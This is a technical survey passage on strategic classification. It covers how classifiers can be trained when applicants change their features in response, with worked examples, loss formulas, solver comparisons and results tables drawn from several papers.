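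The learner needs the average of the loss over an applicant's possible responses, which can be very different from the loss at the average response. Suppose an applicant starts at 1.4, moves to a threshold of 2.4 half the time, and otherwise stays there. The bank would accept this applicant half the time, but it would always reject someone at the average position of 1.9.

Score-function estimators differentiate that average directly. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, distinguishes between parameters inside the function being averaged and parameters of the distribution that produces the random draws. When θ is a parameter of the distribution p_θ, and the loss does not otherwise depend on it, the derivative of the average loss is

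E[L(z) · ∂ ln p_θ(z)/∂θ]

This formula uses only the value of the loss, so it works even when L jumps. The drawback is high variance, as Lee and colleagues also note. In the example, if the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its threshold for each of 1,000 applicants and multiplies each error by that applicant's noise, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.16, about as large as the slope itself. Smoothing with a curve of the same width gives a standard error of 0.025.

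Testing each applicant at two thresholds, equally far above and below t, cuts the standard error to 0.04, because most applicants receive the same decision at both and their contributions cancel. *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) tested a two-point method on strategic classification, using 12,272 training records and measuring the hinge loss after agents had responded. The method outperformed the baselines without using any derivative of the response.

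### Making the classifier random

The bank could also make its actual decisions random. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), the learner publishes a set of classifiers with their probabilities and draws one at random for each decision. Agents know the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, since a fixed classifier is a random rule that puts all its probability on one classifier.

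Choosing a classifier at random can be strictly better than using a single one when it discourages people with negative labels. In one example, a cluster of negative cases lies between two clusters of positive ones, and the negative cases can reach a threshold on either side. They all reach the best single threshold, and the error is 61%. If the learner picks one of two thresholds at random, each negative case can satisfy only one, so they succeed half the time and the error falls to 50%. Other people stop trying, because a 50% chance of acceptance isn't worth the effort or because one of the two classifiers already accepts them.

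Geary and Gouk also compared pairs of decision trees with the best single tree on three datasets. Over a range of gaming costs, the pairs raised strategic accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on card fraud, 8 on consumer credit and 15 on house prices, measured on a single split of the data. The gap disappeared when the cost of gaming was very high or very low. Keeping a single tree secret worked at least as well as the random pair at first, but it lost its advantage once agents had pooled about 100 observed decisions, while the random pair kept its own.

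Choosing at random between two classifiers does not give the learner a gradient, because the chance of acceptance still jumps, from 0 to ½ and from ½ to 1. Geary and Gouk could not use smooth surrogates either, because smoothing each classifier creates interactions between the classifiers that the real ones do not have. They computed exact responses to their tree classifiers, tried 2,000 random combinations, and kept the best. They name finding an efficient training method as the main open problem.

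Drawing the threshold at random from a continuous range does remove the jump in simple cases. In the example with two normal distributions, suppose the bank draws its threshold uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, and applicants gain 1 from a loan and lose 1 per unit they move. An applicant who raises the feature by 0.1 then adds at most 0.1 to their expected gain and loses 0.1, so nobody benefits from moving. The expected error on each applicant changes continuously as the bank shifts the range, and the per-applicant derivatives average to the true slope. Accuracy is 83.2%, compared with 84.1% for the best fixed threshold. But under that fixed threshold, 24% of applicants move, and the average loss from moving is 0.12 over all applicants.

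Random decisions treat identical people differently, which Geary and Gouk acknowledge as a fairness concern. They add that the scheme is credible only if the learner really draws its decisions at random, which may require an audit.

### Do real responses jump?

The jump follows from the assumption that agents know the rule exactly and respond perfectly. Such agents either stop exactly at the boundary or don't move. In the example with a threshold of 0, 24% of applicants would end up with a feature of exactly 0, and nobody would have one between −1 and 0. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if the data are still continuous after people have responded, no cost function that increases with distance can explain the data as the responses of such agents.

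Varying the cost of moving from person to person changes who moves but not where they stop, so people still bunch up at the boundary. If people respond only approximately, the bunch spreads out, but a gap remains below the boundary because no one has a reason to move and stop short of it.

Real data mostly lack both features. Many lenders used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans in 2003, but credit scores from that year show no break there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and researchers found no significant break at the rounding points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but only because teachers adjusted them during grading. The jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. In the Kenyan app experiment, participants who saw the rule's coefficients tended to move in the right direction, though their responses varied a lot,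 and those who did not see them often moved in the wrong direction.

This evidence is strongest on how precisely people can control a feature. Teachers could set a score to the exact mark, and scores bunched there, whereas students did not have that control. The credit data are harder to interpret because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues point out, lenders may use different cutoffs and other information.

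The gap also explains why stable points disappear when some people don't respond. Everyone who responds and is within reach of the published threshold moves up to it, so the only people left just below it are those who never respond. A bank that retrains sees that some of them would probably repay, and lowers its threshold to accept them. The people who respond then move to the new threshold, and the bank has to raise it again. In a simulation with 100,000 people, retraining made the threshold swing widely even when almost everyone responded.

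In the noisy response model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, each agent sees the classifier's parameters with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ and responds optimally to what they see. Some therefore stop short of the true boundary and others go past it. Nobody spends more than acceptance is worth, as some might if the noise were in the response itself. When the classifier's parameters change by a distance d, the share of the population whose data differ is at most d/(2σ). With one feature, this smoothness guarantees that a locally stable point exists, even if some people never respond. At such a point, no small change to the classifier improves its performance on the data it has caused.

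Planning for perfect agents also makes a bank too strict. In the example, however small the noise, half of the applicants who try to reach the boundary aim slightly too low, and the bank rejects them. A threshold of 1 is best against perfect agents, but here it gives the bank an accuracy of 79.0%. A threshold of 0.5 gives 81.2% and requires less effort from applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a more general result for rules with one threshold. Under mild conditions, perfect agents lead to the highest optimal threshold and the greatest social burden among all populations in which nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth and nobody does worse when the threshold falls.

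### A numerical trick or a better model of people?

Smoothing can be partly a model of how people behave and partly a way to get a usable gradient, and the balance depends on its form. Berthet and colleagues present their noise as a model of agents who choose with uncertain knowledge, and field data support the idea that people respond noisily. The smoothed payoff in the response layer is less realistic, because it makes every applicant near the boundary move part of the way, whereas noise makes some applicants move all the way and others not at all. Levanon and Rosenfeld also chose different temperatures for training and testing, so they treated the temperature as a setting and did not estimate it from behaviour.

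A more realistic model does not by itself make the gradient easy to compute. An applicant who sees the threshold as t + 0.1 moves to t + 0.1, so their score stays at 0.1 when t changes and the total derivative is still zero. They still give up suddenly once the threshold they see is out of reach. Noise in the responses makes the average loss smooth, but to find its slope the learner still needs the boundary term, a score-function estimator or a smooth curve.

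If the noise is meant to describe people, the learner has to measure it. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest surveying people about how they perceive the classifier, which would let the bank estimate σ without deploying anything. But their guarantee is weak when the estimate is wrong. It bounds the loss in accuracy by the square root of the product of the number of features and the relative error in σ². If the estimate of σ² is 10% too high, the bound is 32 percentage points with one feature. With ten features, as in the credit-scoring data, it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

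## Can the two-level problem be turned into one level?

Training through agents' responses requires solving every agent's problem again each time the classifier changes. A learner can avoid this by writing the task as a single optimisation problem in which the response appears as an equation, a formula or a term in the loss.

### Putting the response in as an equation

Brückner and Scheffer reduced the two-level problem to one level for spam filters in 2011 by replacing each sender's problem with its optimality condition. The learner then searches over the filter and the rewritten emails together, subject to one condition per email.

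For a linear filter the condition is short. Suppose a sender minimises ℓ(w·x′) + (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖², where ℓ is the sender's loss from the filter's score and γ sets the cost of rewriting. Setting the slope to zero gives

x′ = x + τw, with τ = −ℓ′(w·x′)/γ

The sender always changes the email's features along w, so a single number τ describes the response, even if the email has 10,000 features. The score becomes w·x + τ‖w‖². If ℓ is ln(1 + eˢ), γ is 1 and w has length 1, the sender of an email with a spam score of 2 chooses τ = −0.77, which lowers the score to 1.23.

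The same trick works in the earlier worked example, where the learner chooses a weight θ and the agent presents z′. Minimising θ²/2 − z′θ subject to the condition 4(z′ − 1) − θ = 0 gives θ = 2 and z′ = 1.5. The multiplier on the condition is 0.5, which is the negative of the vector π that the adjoint method computes. A solver for the one-level problem therefore does the same calculation as implicit differentiation, but it can adjust the classifier and the responses at the same time and doesn't have to solve the agents' problems exactly until the end.

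The condition identifies the best response only if the sender's problem is convex, and a loan applicant's problem is not. The one-level problem is also not convex, because τ multiplies ‖w‖², so a general solver may stop at a poor filter.

### The strategic hinge

If the learner has a formula for the decision each agent will receive, it can drop the agents' responses from the problem. Levanon and Rosenfeld used this in 2022 to build the strategic hinge, a surrogate loss for linear classifiers.

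The ordinary hinge loss has two problems when a learner applies it to features that agents have changed. First, every agent who moves ends up with a score of zero, so the loss has a flat stretch as wide as the agents' reach. Second, the margin stops being useful for choosing a classifier. When several lines separate two groups perfectly, a support vector machine picks the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest point, because such lines tend to do well on new data. But if even one agent moves, the nearest point is on the line and the margin is zero. The margin therefore can't be used to choose among separating lines that make somebody move.

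Their solution is to measure distance on the original features. Under straight-line costs, an agent with reach r wins acceptance if w·x + b is at least −r‖w‖, so the agent's distance from a change of decision is the distance to that shifted boundary. Putting the shifted score into the hinge gives

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b + r‖w‖))

The loss contains no best response, and ordinary training software can differentiate it. It is also never below the strategic error.

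The table compares the two losses for a weight vector of length 1 and a reach of 1:

| Original score | Defaulter, hinge after moving | Defaulter, strategic hinge | Repayer, hinge after moving | Repayer, strategic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The hinge loss on moved features jumps to 1 when a defaulter comes within reach of approval and stays there. The strategic hinge rises steadily over the same range, so a defaulter at −0.8, who is closer to being correctly rejected, gets a lower loss than one at −0.2.

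This difference decides the outcome for the bank with five applicants, which the hinge on moved features left at 60% accuracy. The total strategic hinge loss keeps falling from 3.7 at a threshold of 1.6 to 1.9 at 2.6, where the bank classifies everyone correctly. In the population with two normal groups, the strategic hinge leads to the best possible threshold, 1, which the hinge on moved features missed even with its boundary term included.

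### The ordinary hinge with a shifted bias

Levanon and Rosenfeld omit the bias b from most of their formulas. With b included, the strategic hinge for loan applicants turns out to be familiar. Write b′ for b + r‖w‖. The loss is then max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b′)), which is the ordinary hinge on the original features. A learner who minimises the strategic hinge therefore finds the same classifier as one who trains a standard support vector machine on the original data and then lowers the bias by r‖w‖. (The usual penalty on the length of w doesn't change this, because it leaves the bias alone.)

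The strategic hinge does more when agents want different things. Let z be the decision an agent wants, +1 or −1. The general form is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b + z·r‖w‖))

Loan applicants all want approval, so they all have z = 1. An adversary who wants the wrong decision has z = −y, and the loss then requires an extra margin of r‖w‖ on every example. Levanon and Rosenfeld's main case is a user who wants the correct decision but has only a noisy estimate of it, so z usually equals y. Some users then raise their scores while others lower them, and no single shift of the boundary can account for both.

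For other kinds of response, they define an agent's strategic distance as the distance from x to the nearest original point that would receive a different decision after responding. The general loss multiplies this distance by ‖w‖, makes it positive if the decision is correct and negative if not, and applies the hinge to the result. Computing the distance can require solving another optimisation problem, so outside the simple cases training can still involve two levels.

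### Tests on synthetic data and on coats

The synthetic tests had two features and 25 training examples per group, and Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated each test 30 times. In the easy version of strategic classification, the positive group was centred at 15 on the first feature and the negative group at 4, with a reach of 2. In the hard version, the centres were 2.25 and −2.25. The hinge loss on moved features learned more slowly in the easy version and failed in the hard one.

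Training on moved features required replacing the jump in the response with an S-shaped curve. The failure in the hard version could come from that curve, the flat stretch or the missing boundary term, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Since the strategic hinge matches ordinary training here, the result is also evidence that a learner with a linear rule and one known reach can do better by not simulating responses.

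The test on coats is a different problem because the users want accurate predictions. The data cover 290 shoppers and 300 coats, with each shopper's ratings of 40 coats reduced to like or dislike. Each shopper adjusts the features they report so that the system's predictions agree with their opinions of n coats they have tried, with a penalty equal to the squared distance they move the features. The system then predicts whether they will like other coats. The shopper is in effect training a classifier, with the reported features as its weights.

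If the shopper minimises squared error, the response has a formula and is linear in the original features. Levanon and Rosenfeld differentiated through that formula, and approximated the strategic distance with a second least-squares problem that also has a formula. They compared this with a system trained on the standard hinge as if nobody would respond:

| How shoppers respond | Past coats | Gain over the standard hinge |
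|---|---|---|
| Squared error, as the system assumes | 12 | 5.7% |
| Squared error, as the system assumes | 24 | 6.4% |
| Hinge or logistic loss | 12 | 3.8%, then no further growth |

The gain was clear with only four past coats. It was smaller when shoppers used a different loss from the one the system assumed, so part of the 6.4% depends on the system modeling shoppers correctly. The ratings are real, but the shoppers' responses are simulated, and their willingness to edit a profile is assumed.

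### Other costs and the dual norm

The term r‖w‖ is the most that an agent can raise their score within their reach. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld extend it to any cost that grows with some norm of the movement. The largest possible rise in the score is then the reach multiplied by

‖w‖\* = the maximum of w·v over all movements v of size 1

which mathematicians call the dual norm of w. The cost-aware strategic hinge is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b + r‖w‖\*)). For w = (3, 4) and different costs, the dual norm is:

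| Cost of moving | Dual norm of (3, 4) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 5 | raises both features, in proportion to their weights |
| Price of 1 per unit for each feature | 4 | raises only the second feature |
| Price of 1 for the first feature, 2 for the second | 3 | raises only the first feature |
| Straight-line distance, second feature twice as hard to move | 3.6 | raises both, the first by more |

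A feature therefore adds to the term in proportion to its weight and in inverse proportion to the cost of changing it. If the bank puts a large weight on documents that are easy to change, it has to shift its boundary a long way.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also corrected Levanon and Rosenfeld's generalisation bound, which limits how much higher the error on new people can be than the loss on the training sample. The proof of the original bound measures how well the possible classifiers could fit random labels, and in that step it dropped the contribution of r‖w‖. The corrected bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strategic error is at most the average strategic hinge loss on the training sample plus

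[B(4X + r) + 3√ln(1/δ)] / √n

where n is the number of training examples, X limits the size of the feature vectors and B limits the size of w. With B, X and r all equal to 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 10.2 percentage points, of which the restored part is one point. The bound holds for all the costs under consideration at once, a property that a learner who doesn't know the true cost needs.

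### Why the loss is convex for defaulters but not for repayers

For a defaulter, the expression inside the strategic hinge is 1 + w·x + b + r‖w‖\*. A norm is convex, so this sum is convex, and so is the larger of the sum and zero. For a repayer, the norm has a minus sign, so the loss may not be convex. Suppose a repayer has a single feature equal to 0 and a reach of 1, and b = 0. The loss is then max(0, 1 − |w|), which is 1 at w = 0 and zero at w = 1 and w = −1. Moving w from 0 toward either 1 or −1 lowers the loss because it makes it easier for the repayer to change the feature enough to be accepted.

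Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld remove the hump by adding a penalty of λr‖w‖\* to the average loss. With λ equal to the share of positive examples, each repayer's loss becomes

max(0, 1 − w·x − b − r‖w‖\*) + r‖w‖\* = max(r‖w‖\*, 1 − w·x − b)

The right-hand side is the larger of two convex functions, so it is convex. In the example it is max(|w|, 1), which has no hump. The usual penalty on the Euclidean length of w would have to be much larger. If the easiest feature to change has a hundredth of the standard cost, the proof in the paper's appendix requires λ to be a hundred times the share of positive examples. (The theorem in the main text states a different threshold, with the inverse cost matrix in place of its square root.) A penalty that large would shrink the weights on all features, including those that are too hard for anyone to change.

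With one known cost and a free bias, the learner doesn't need the penalty. Substituting b′ = b + r‖w‖\* turns the loss into the ordinary hinge, which is convex in w and b′, so the nonconvexity in the original variables creates no bad local minima. The penalty matters when the learner prepares for many possible costs at once, because the dual norm varies with the cost and no single substitution works for all of them.

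### Games with squared errors

In one family of Stackelberg games, the two-level problem has an exact one-level form that a computer can solve to the global optimum. Both sides minimise squared errors. The learner predicts a number yᵢ from features xᵢ with a linear rule w. The person who supplies the data wants the prediction to be zᵢ, and presents the x′ that minimises

(w·x′ − zᵢ)² + γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖²

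An example is an insurer that predicts medical costs from what customers report, while each customer wants a prediction 300 dollars lower. The condition for the best x′ is linear, and solving it gives the prediction after the response:

w·x′ = (w·xᵢ + αzᵢ) / (1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the one the customer wants. If the original prediction is 5,000 dollars, the customer wants 4,700 and α is 1, the prediction becomes 4,850. Larger weights raise α and bring the prediction closer to what the customer wants.

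The learner must still choose w so that these averages are close to the true yᵢ. This problem has only one level, but its objective is a ratio of quadratic expressions and is not convex. The fastest method from 2020 found the best w by bisection, solving a semidefinite program at each step. Semidefinite programs are convex problems in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and they become slow to solve as the number of features grows.

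Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced about 30 of these programs with one in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*. They treat α as a separate variable, tied to w by one quadratic equation. The lowest achievable loss is then the largest number μ such that no permitted w and α give the learner a loss below μ. A result called the S-lemma turns this requirement on μ into an equivalent condition on a matrix, even though the original problem is not convex. They also simplified the semidefinite program to a second-order cone program, which made the method up to 20,000 times as fast as bisection. The simplification requires computing the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with one row per feature, which takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of features.

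Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoided that step with a change of variables:

w̃ = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1)

Substituting α = ‖w‖²/γ shows that ‖w̃‖² + α̃² is always 1, so the new variables lie on a sphere. The map is the stereographic projection that cartographers use to relate a flat map to a globe. In the new variables the prediction is linear:

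(√γ/2) w̃·xᵢ + ((1 + α̃)/2) zᵢ

The learner's problem is now ordinary least squares with the requirement that the solution have length 1. Every point on the sphere has a matching w except the pole α̃ = 1, which corresponds to infinitely large weights.

Least squares on a sphere is not convex either, but there is a test for whether a solution is globally optimal. The loss is r·Hr + 2g·r plus a constant, where r contains the new variables. A point r of length 1 is a global minimum exactly when some number λ satisfies (H + λI)r = −g and H + λI has no negative eigenvalues. The 2022 method builds the solution from products of the data matrix with vectors. If the data has N non-zero entries, the method gets within ε of the optimum in time proportional to N/√ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

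In April 2026, Wei and colleagues proposed a different solver for the same sphere problem. It keeps two copies of r. One copy minimises the squared error without the length requirement, the other is rescaled to length 1, and a correction term pulls them together over repeated rounds. The matrix used to update the first copy never changes, so the solver factorises it once. For dense data with n features, the factorisation takes about n³/3 operations, and each later round takes on the order of n².

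The running times below are in seconds, with one entry in 10,000 non-zero in the sparse data:

| Data (examples × features) | Timed by | Cone program, 2021 | Sphere method, 2022 | Two-copy solver, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20,000 × 10,000 | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 114 | 6.1 | |
| Dense, 20,000 × 10,000 | Wei and colleagues | 31 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Sparse, 15,000 × 30,000 | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 991 | 0.037 | |
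| Sparse, 15,000 × 30,000 | Wei and colleagues | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| Sparse, 90,000 × 30,000 | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 1,085 | 0.12 | |
| Sparse, 90,000 × 30,000 | Wei and colleagues | 490 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

Wei and colleagues used a newer computer, on which the cone program ran two to four times as fast as in 2022. But the 2022 sphere method took 2.6 to 36 times as long as its designers had reported. The 2026 solver's advantage on sparse data with few examples depends on that slower rerun, in which the sphere method took 0.68 seconds, about 18 times the 0.037 seconds reported in 2022.

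Wei and colleagues prove that their solver approaches a point that satisfies the KKT conditions, and argue that every such point is globally optimal. But global optimality also requires that H + λI have no negative eigenvalues. For example, the point on the unit circle nearest to (0.5, 0) is (1, 0), but the farthest point, (−1, 0), also satisfies the KKT conditions, with λ = −1.5 and an eigenvalue of −0.5. If the solver's penalty setting is 5 and it starts exactly at (−1, 0) with no correction, it converges to that point, although a start slightly to one side moves away from it. On real data about wine, buildings and insurance, the solver's loss matched that of the cone program to within 0.01%, so the gap affects the proof more than the results. A user can confirm that a solution is globally optimal by checking the eigenvalue condition once the solver stops.

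These algorithms are less useful to a bank than their speed suggests. The learner has to know what prediction each person wants, and the model assumes that people dislike a prediction that is too favourable as much as one that is too unfavourable by the same amount. This fits a seller with a target price better than a loan applicant, who only needs to pass a threshold. Even the slower methods are quick on the credit-scoring data, which has ten features.

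### Value functions and penalties

Problems without a convenient formula can still have one level if the learner uses the agent's best achievable result. As before, let g(z, θ) be the agent's cost minus gain, and let v(θ) be its lowest value over all z. This v is called the value function. The difference g(z, θ) − v(θ) is how much worse off the agent is at z than at their best response, and it is zero only if z is a best response. The learner can therefore minimise

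L(θ, z) + ρ[g(z, θ) − v(θ)]

over θ and z together, where the penalty weight ρ sets how strictly the modelled agent has to look after their own interests.

This needs only first derivatives. When θ changes slightly, the best response moves, but g is flat in z at its minimum, so the movement has no first-order effect on v. The derivative of v is therefore ∂g/∂θ with z held at the best response. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use the general version of this fact, Danskin's theorem, for another purpose.

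For each θ the learner solves the agent's problem twice, once as it is and once with L/ρ added, and compares the two solutions. That makes the method equivalent to equilibrium propagation with β = 1/ρ. In the worked example, where the best weight is 2, training ends at these weights:

| Penalty weight ρ | Weight θ that training reaches | Average loss after real responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
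| 2 | 2.67 | −0.889 |
| 10 | 2.11 | −0.997 |
| 100 | 2.01 | −1.000 |

When ρ is small, the learner is trained as if agents will partly act in its favour, and it overshoots. A large ρ magnifies solver errors, as a small β does.

Constraints affect the value function less than they affect the response. For the applicant who starts on the boundary at (0.6, 0.8), the response has a kink, but the lowest cost of being accepted has derivative zero there. A fixed constraint, such as a debt that cannot be negative, leaves the formula for the derivative of v unchanged as long as the best response is unique. If the constraint depends on the classifier, as when z must lie on the accepting side, the derivative also includes the constraint's multiplier. For the applicant at (0, 0), with w = (3, 4) and b = 5, the lowest cost is 0.5 and rises by 0.2 per unit of b, which is the multiplier λ from the KKT conditions.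 Leaving out the multiplier would give a derivative of zero.

The approach also requires the true minimum of g, since v is defined by it. Convergence proofs usually guarantee this by assuming that g curves upwards in z, which rules out a yes-or-no gain. But with a linear rule, an applicant's only sensible options are to stay put or move to the boundary, so the learner can find the minimum by comparing the two. The penalty then smooths the jump in the loss. If a defaulter would be better off by 0.05 after moving, modelling them as staying put adds 0.05ρ to the penalised loss but avoids an error worth 1, so the modelled defaulter stays put whenever ρ is below 20. The loss on a defaulter therefore rises gradually from 0 to 1 as their benefit from moving rises from 0 to 1/ρ. For the two normal groups at a threshold of 0, ρ = 10 gives a slope of −0.175, close to the true −0.172. With 1,000 applicants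 the standard error is 0.047, so choosing ρ involves the same tradeoff as choosing a temperature.

Hardt and colleagues, Levanon and Rosenfeld, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do not train with this penalty, but simpler value functions appear in their work. One is Levanon and Rosenfeld's social burden, which sums the lowest costs at which qualified people can be accepted. Another is the shifted score in the strategic hinge, w·x + b + r‖w‖, which is the highest score an agent could reach by spending no more than acceptance is worth. Its derivative with respect to w is x + r·w/‖w‖, the point the agent would reach by moving the full distance r in the direction of w. The learner can compute that point without knowing whether the agent will move there or how the agent's response would change with the classifier.

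## What changes when the classifier is a neural network?

The strategic hinge works because one number, r‖w‖, is the most that any agent can raise their score. A neural network has no single w. The direction in which its score rises fastest depends on the input, so two applicants with the same score can be at different distances from the boundary and may have to change different features to cross it. No general formula gives the nearest accepted point, so a solver has to search for it. The response layer does not help, because it works only if the score is linear in whatever agents change.

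The search can fail even on a tiny network. Suppose an applicant has one feature z, and the network's score is the larger of z − 1 and −0.1z − 0.25. The bank accepts scores of zero or more, so it accepts anyone with z ≥ 1 or z ≤ −2.5. An applicant at 0 should move to 1, the nearer cutoff. But at 0 the second expression is larger, and it rises as z falls, so a solver that follows the slope moves toward −2.5.

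### Climbing the raw score

A common shortcut replaces the yes-or-no decision in the agent's payoff with the score itself. The modelled agent then maximises

h(z) − ‖z − x‖²/(2e)

where h is the network's score and a larger e makes features easier to change. This payoff has a slope everywhere that h does, so gradient ascent can work on it. Perdomo and colleagues modelled their loan applicants in this way.

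The trouble is already visible with a linear score, where the solution is z = x + ew. Every agent moves the same distance, e‖w‖, whether or not they need to. Take e = 1 and weights of length 1, and let acceptance be worth 2, so that the true reach is 2:

| Original score | Best response | Response to the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | stays | moves 1 for nothing |
| −0.3 | moves 0.3, accepted | moves 1, accepted |
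| −1.5 | moves 1.5, accepted | moves 1, still rejected |
| −2.5 | stays | moves 1, still rejected |

The distance the modelled agents move also depends on the scale of the weights, which has no effect on decisions. If the bank triples every weight and the bias, it accepts the same people, but the modelled agents move a distance of 3, at a cost of 4.5, for an acceptance worth 2. A learner who discards responses that cost more than acceptance is worth would conclude that nobody responds.

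### The cheapest accepted point

In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) write the agent's problem as a search for the cheapest change that wins acceptance:

minimise c(x, z) over z, subject to h(z) ≥ γ and c(x, z) < 2

The small positive number γ ensures that the agent crosses the boundary, and the second condition is the budget. An agent who cannot meet both conditions does not move. This formulation has no step function, so the flat gain is no longer a problem.

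To solve it, the learner combines the cost and the two conditions into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

c(x, z) − μ₁(h(z) − γ) + μ₂(c(x, z) − 2)

The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ are nonnegative penalties for breaking each condition. The solver lowers this expression by changing z and raises it by changing the multipliers. Consider the applicant at (0, 0) who faces the rule 3z₁ + 4z₂ ≥ 5, with e = 1 and γ = 0. At first μ₁ is zero and the applicant stays at (0, 0), where the score is −5. The solver therefore raises μ₁, and the position that minimizes the expression moves in the direction (3, 4). With a step size of 0.02, μ₁ goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and the applicant moves to (0.3, 0.4), (0.45, 0.6) and (0.525, 0.7). The values converge to μ₁ = 0.2 and (0.6, 0.8), which is the exact projection.

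Two of the printed formulas are wrong. The 2026 Lagrangian has a plus sign before μ₁, which would reward agents for lowering their scores. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, has the correct minus sign. In both papers, the formula for the response to a linear rule has ‖w‖ in the denominator, which should be ‖w‖². The printed formula would move the applicant above to (3, 4), five times too far. These are probably errors only in the text, because the Lagrangian response matched the exact one in a two-dimensional test with a linear classifier.

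A third, more serious mistake is the claim by Geary, Gao and Gouk that the method always finds the best response if the score and the cost are both convex in the features. The guarantee needs a concave score, because that makes the set of accepted points convex. The two-part score at the start of this section is convex, and the solver fails on it. It leaves the applicant at 0 because reaching −2.5 would cost 3.125, which is over the budget, although moving to 1 would cost only 0.5.

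### How many responses does the solver find?

After solving, the learner checks that the new features get the agent accepted and cost less than 2, and restores the original features if they don't. This ensures that the method only moves agents across the boundary if they could cross it at that cost, though it may miss some who could.

Two methods can be compared on a neural network even though nobody knows the true best responses. Geary, Gao and Gouk measure a method's agreement with the true response as the number of people whom both would move across the decision boundary, divided by the number whom at least one would. If a method never moves anyone across who wouldn't truly cross, this ratio is the number of people it finds divided by the true number. Of two such methods, the one that finds more people therefore agrees more closely with the true response. The measure doesn't account for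 where people end up.

The three researchers trained linear classifiers and neural networks on nine datasets as if nobody would respond, then counted the people each method moved across the boundary. The figures are percentages of the test set:

| Dataset | Linear, raw score | Linear, Lagrangian | Network, raw score | Network, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 3.1 | 24.5 | 0.4 | 12.8 |
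| Credit-card default | 1.3 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Employee | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 15.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.8 | 24.9 | 5.0 | 20.9 |
| Houses | 1.5 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 9.5 |
| HR analytics | 3.8 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Mobile c36 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 28.8 |
| Statlog | 1.5 | 32.0 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| Water quality | 0.0 | 16.8 | 0.7 | 12.8 |

The Lagrangian response found more people in 17 of the 18 comparisons, often several times as many. The exception is the network trained on the Employee data. The scale problem may have caused the zeros in the raw-score columns by producing responses that cost too much, which the checks then undid.

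It is less clear how many people the Lagrangian response still misses. Geary, Gao and Gouk set the cost for each dataset so that about half the people could get past a linear classifier. Yet on linear classifiers their method found between 0.3% and 37.6%. If "half" means half of everyone, the solver missed many people. Comparing it with the exact formula, which exists for linear classifiers, would have shown how many.

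### Training on the total derivative

The learner then needs to know how each response changes with the network's parameters θ. The KKT conditions provide this, as they did for the linear boundary. For someone who moved and has budget to spare, they are

(z − x)/e − μ₁∇h(z) = 0 and h(z) = γ

where ∇h(z) is the slope of the score at the new features. Differentiating both gives

(I/e − μ₁∇²h) dz − ∇h dμ₁ = μ₁ (∂∇h/∂θ) dθ

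∇h · dz = −(∂h/∂θ) dθ

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* gives a full system with a further row for the budget, which drops out when the budget is not binding. The misprinted sign also appears in that system. For the applicant at (0, 0), the correct effect of w₁ on the new position is (0.056, −0.192), but the printed version gives (−0.2, 0). The score after the response changes by the same amount in both versions, so the error would not affect a loss that depends only on the score if the learner solved the system exactly.

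Geary, Gao and Gouk compared four ways of training a network with two hidden layers of 128 units:

- The blind baseline ignores responses.
- Two versions retrain by gradient steps on the changed features and use only the direct derivative. One takes its responses from the raw score, the other from the Lagrangian.
- The last uses the Lagrangian response and adds the indirect derivative, giving the total derivative.

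At test time they computed both kinds of response and counted a person as moving across if either method managed it. All features were equally easy to change. Strategic accuracy, in percent, was:

| Dataset | Blind baseline | Direct, raw score | Direct, Lagrangian | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit-card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
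| Employee | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

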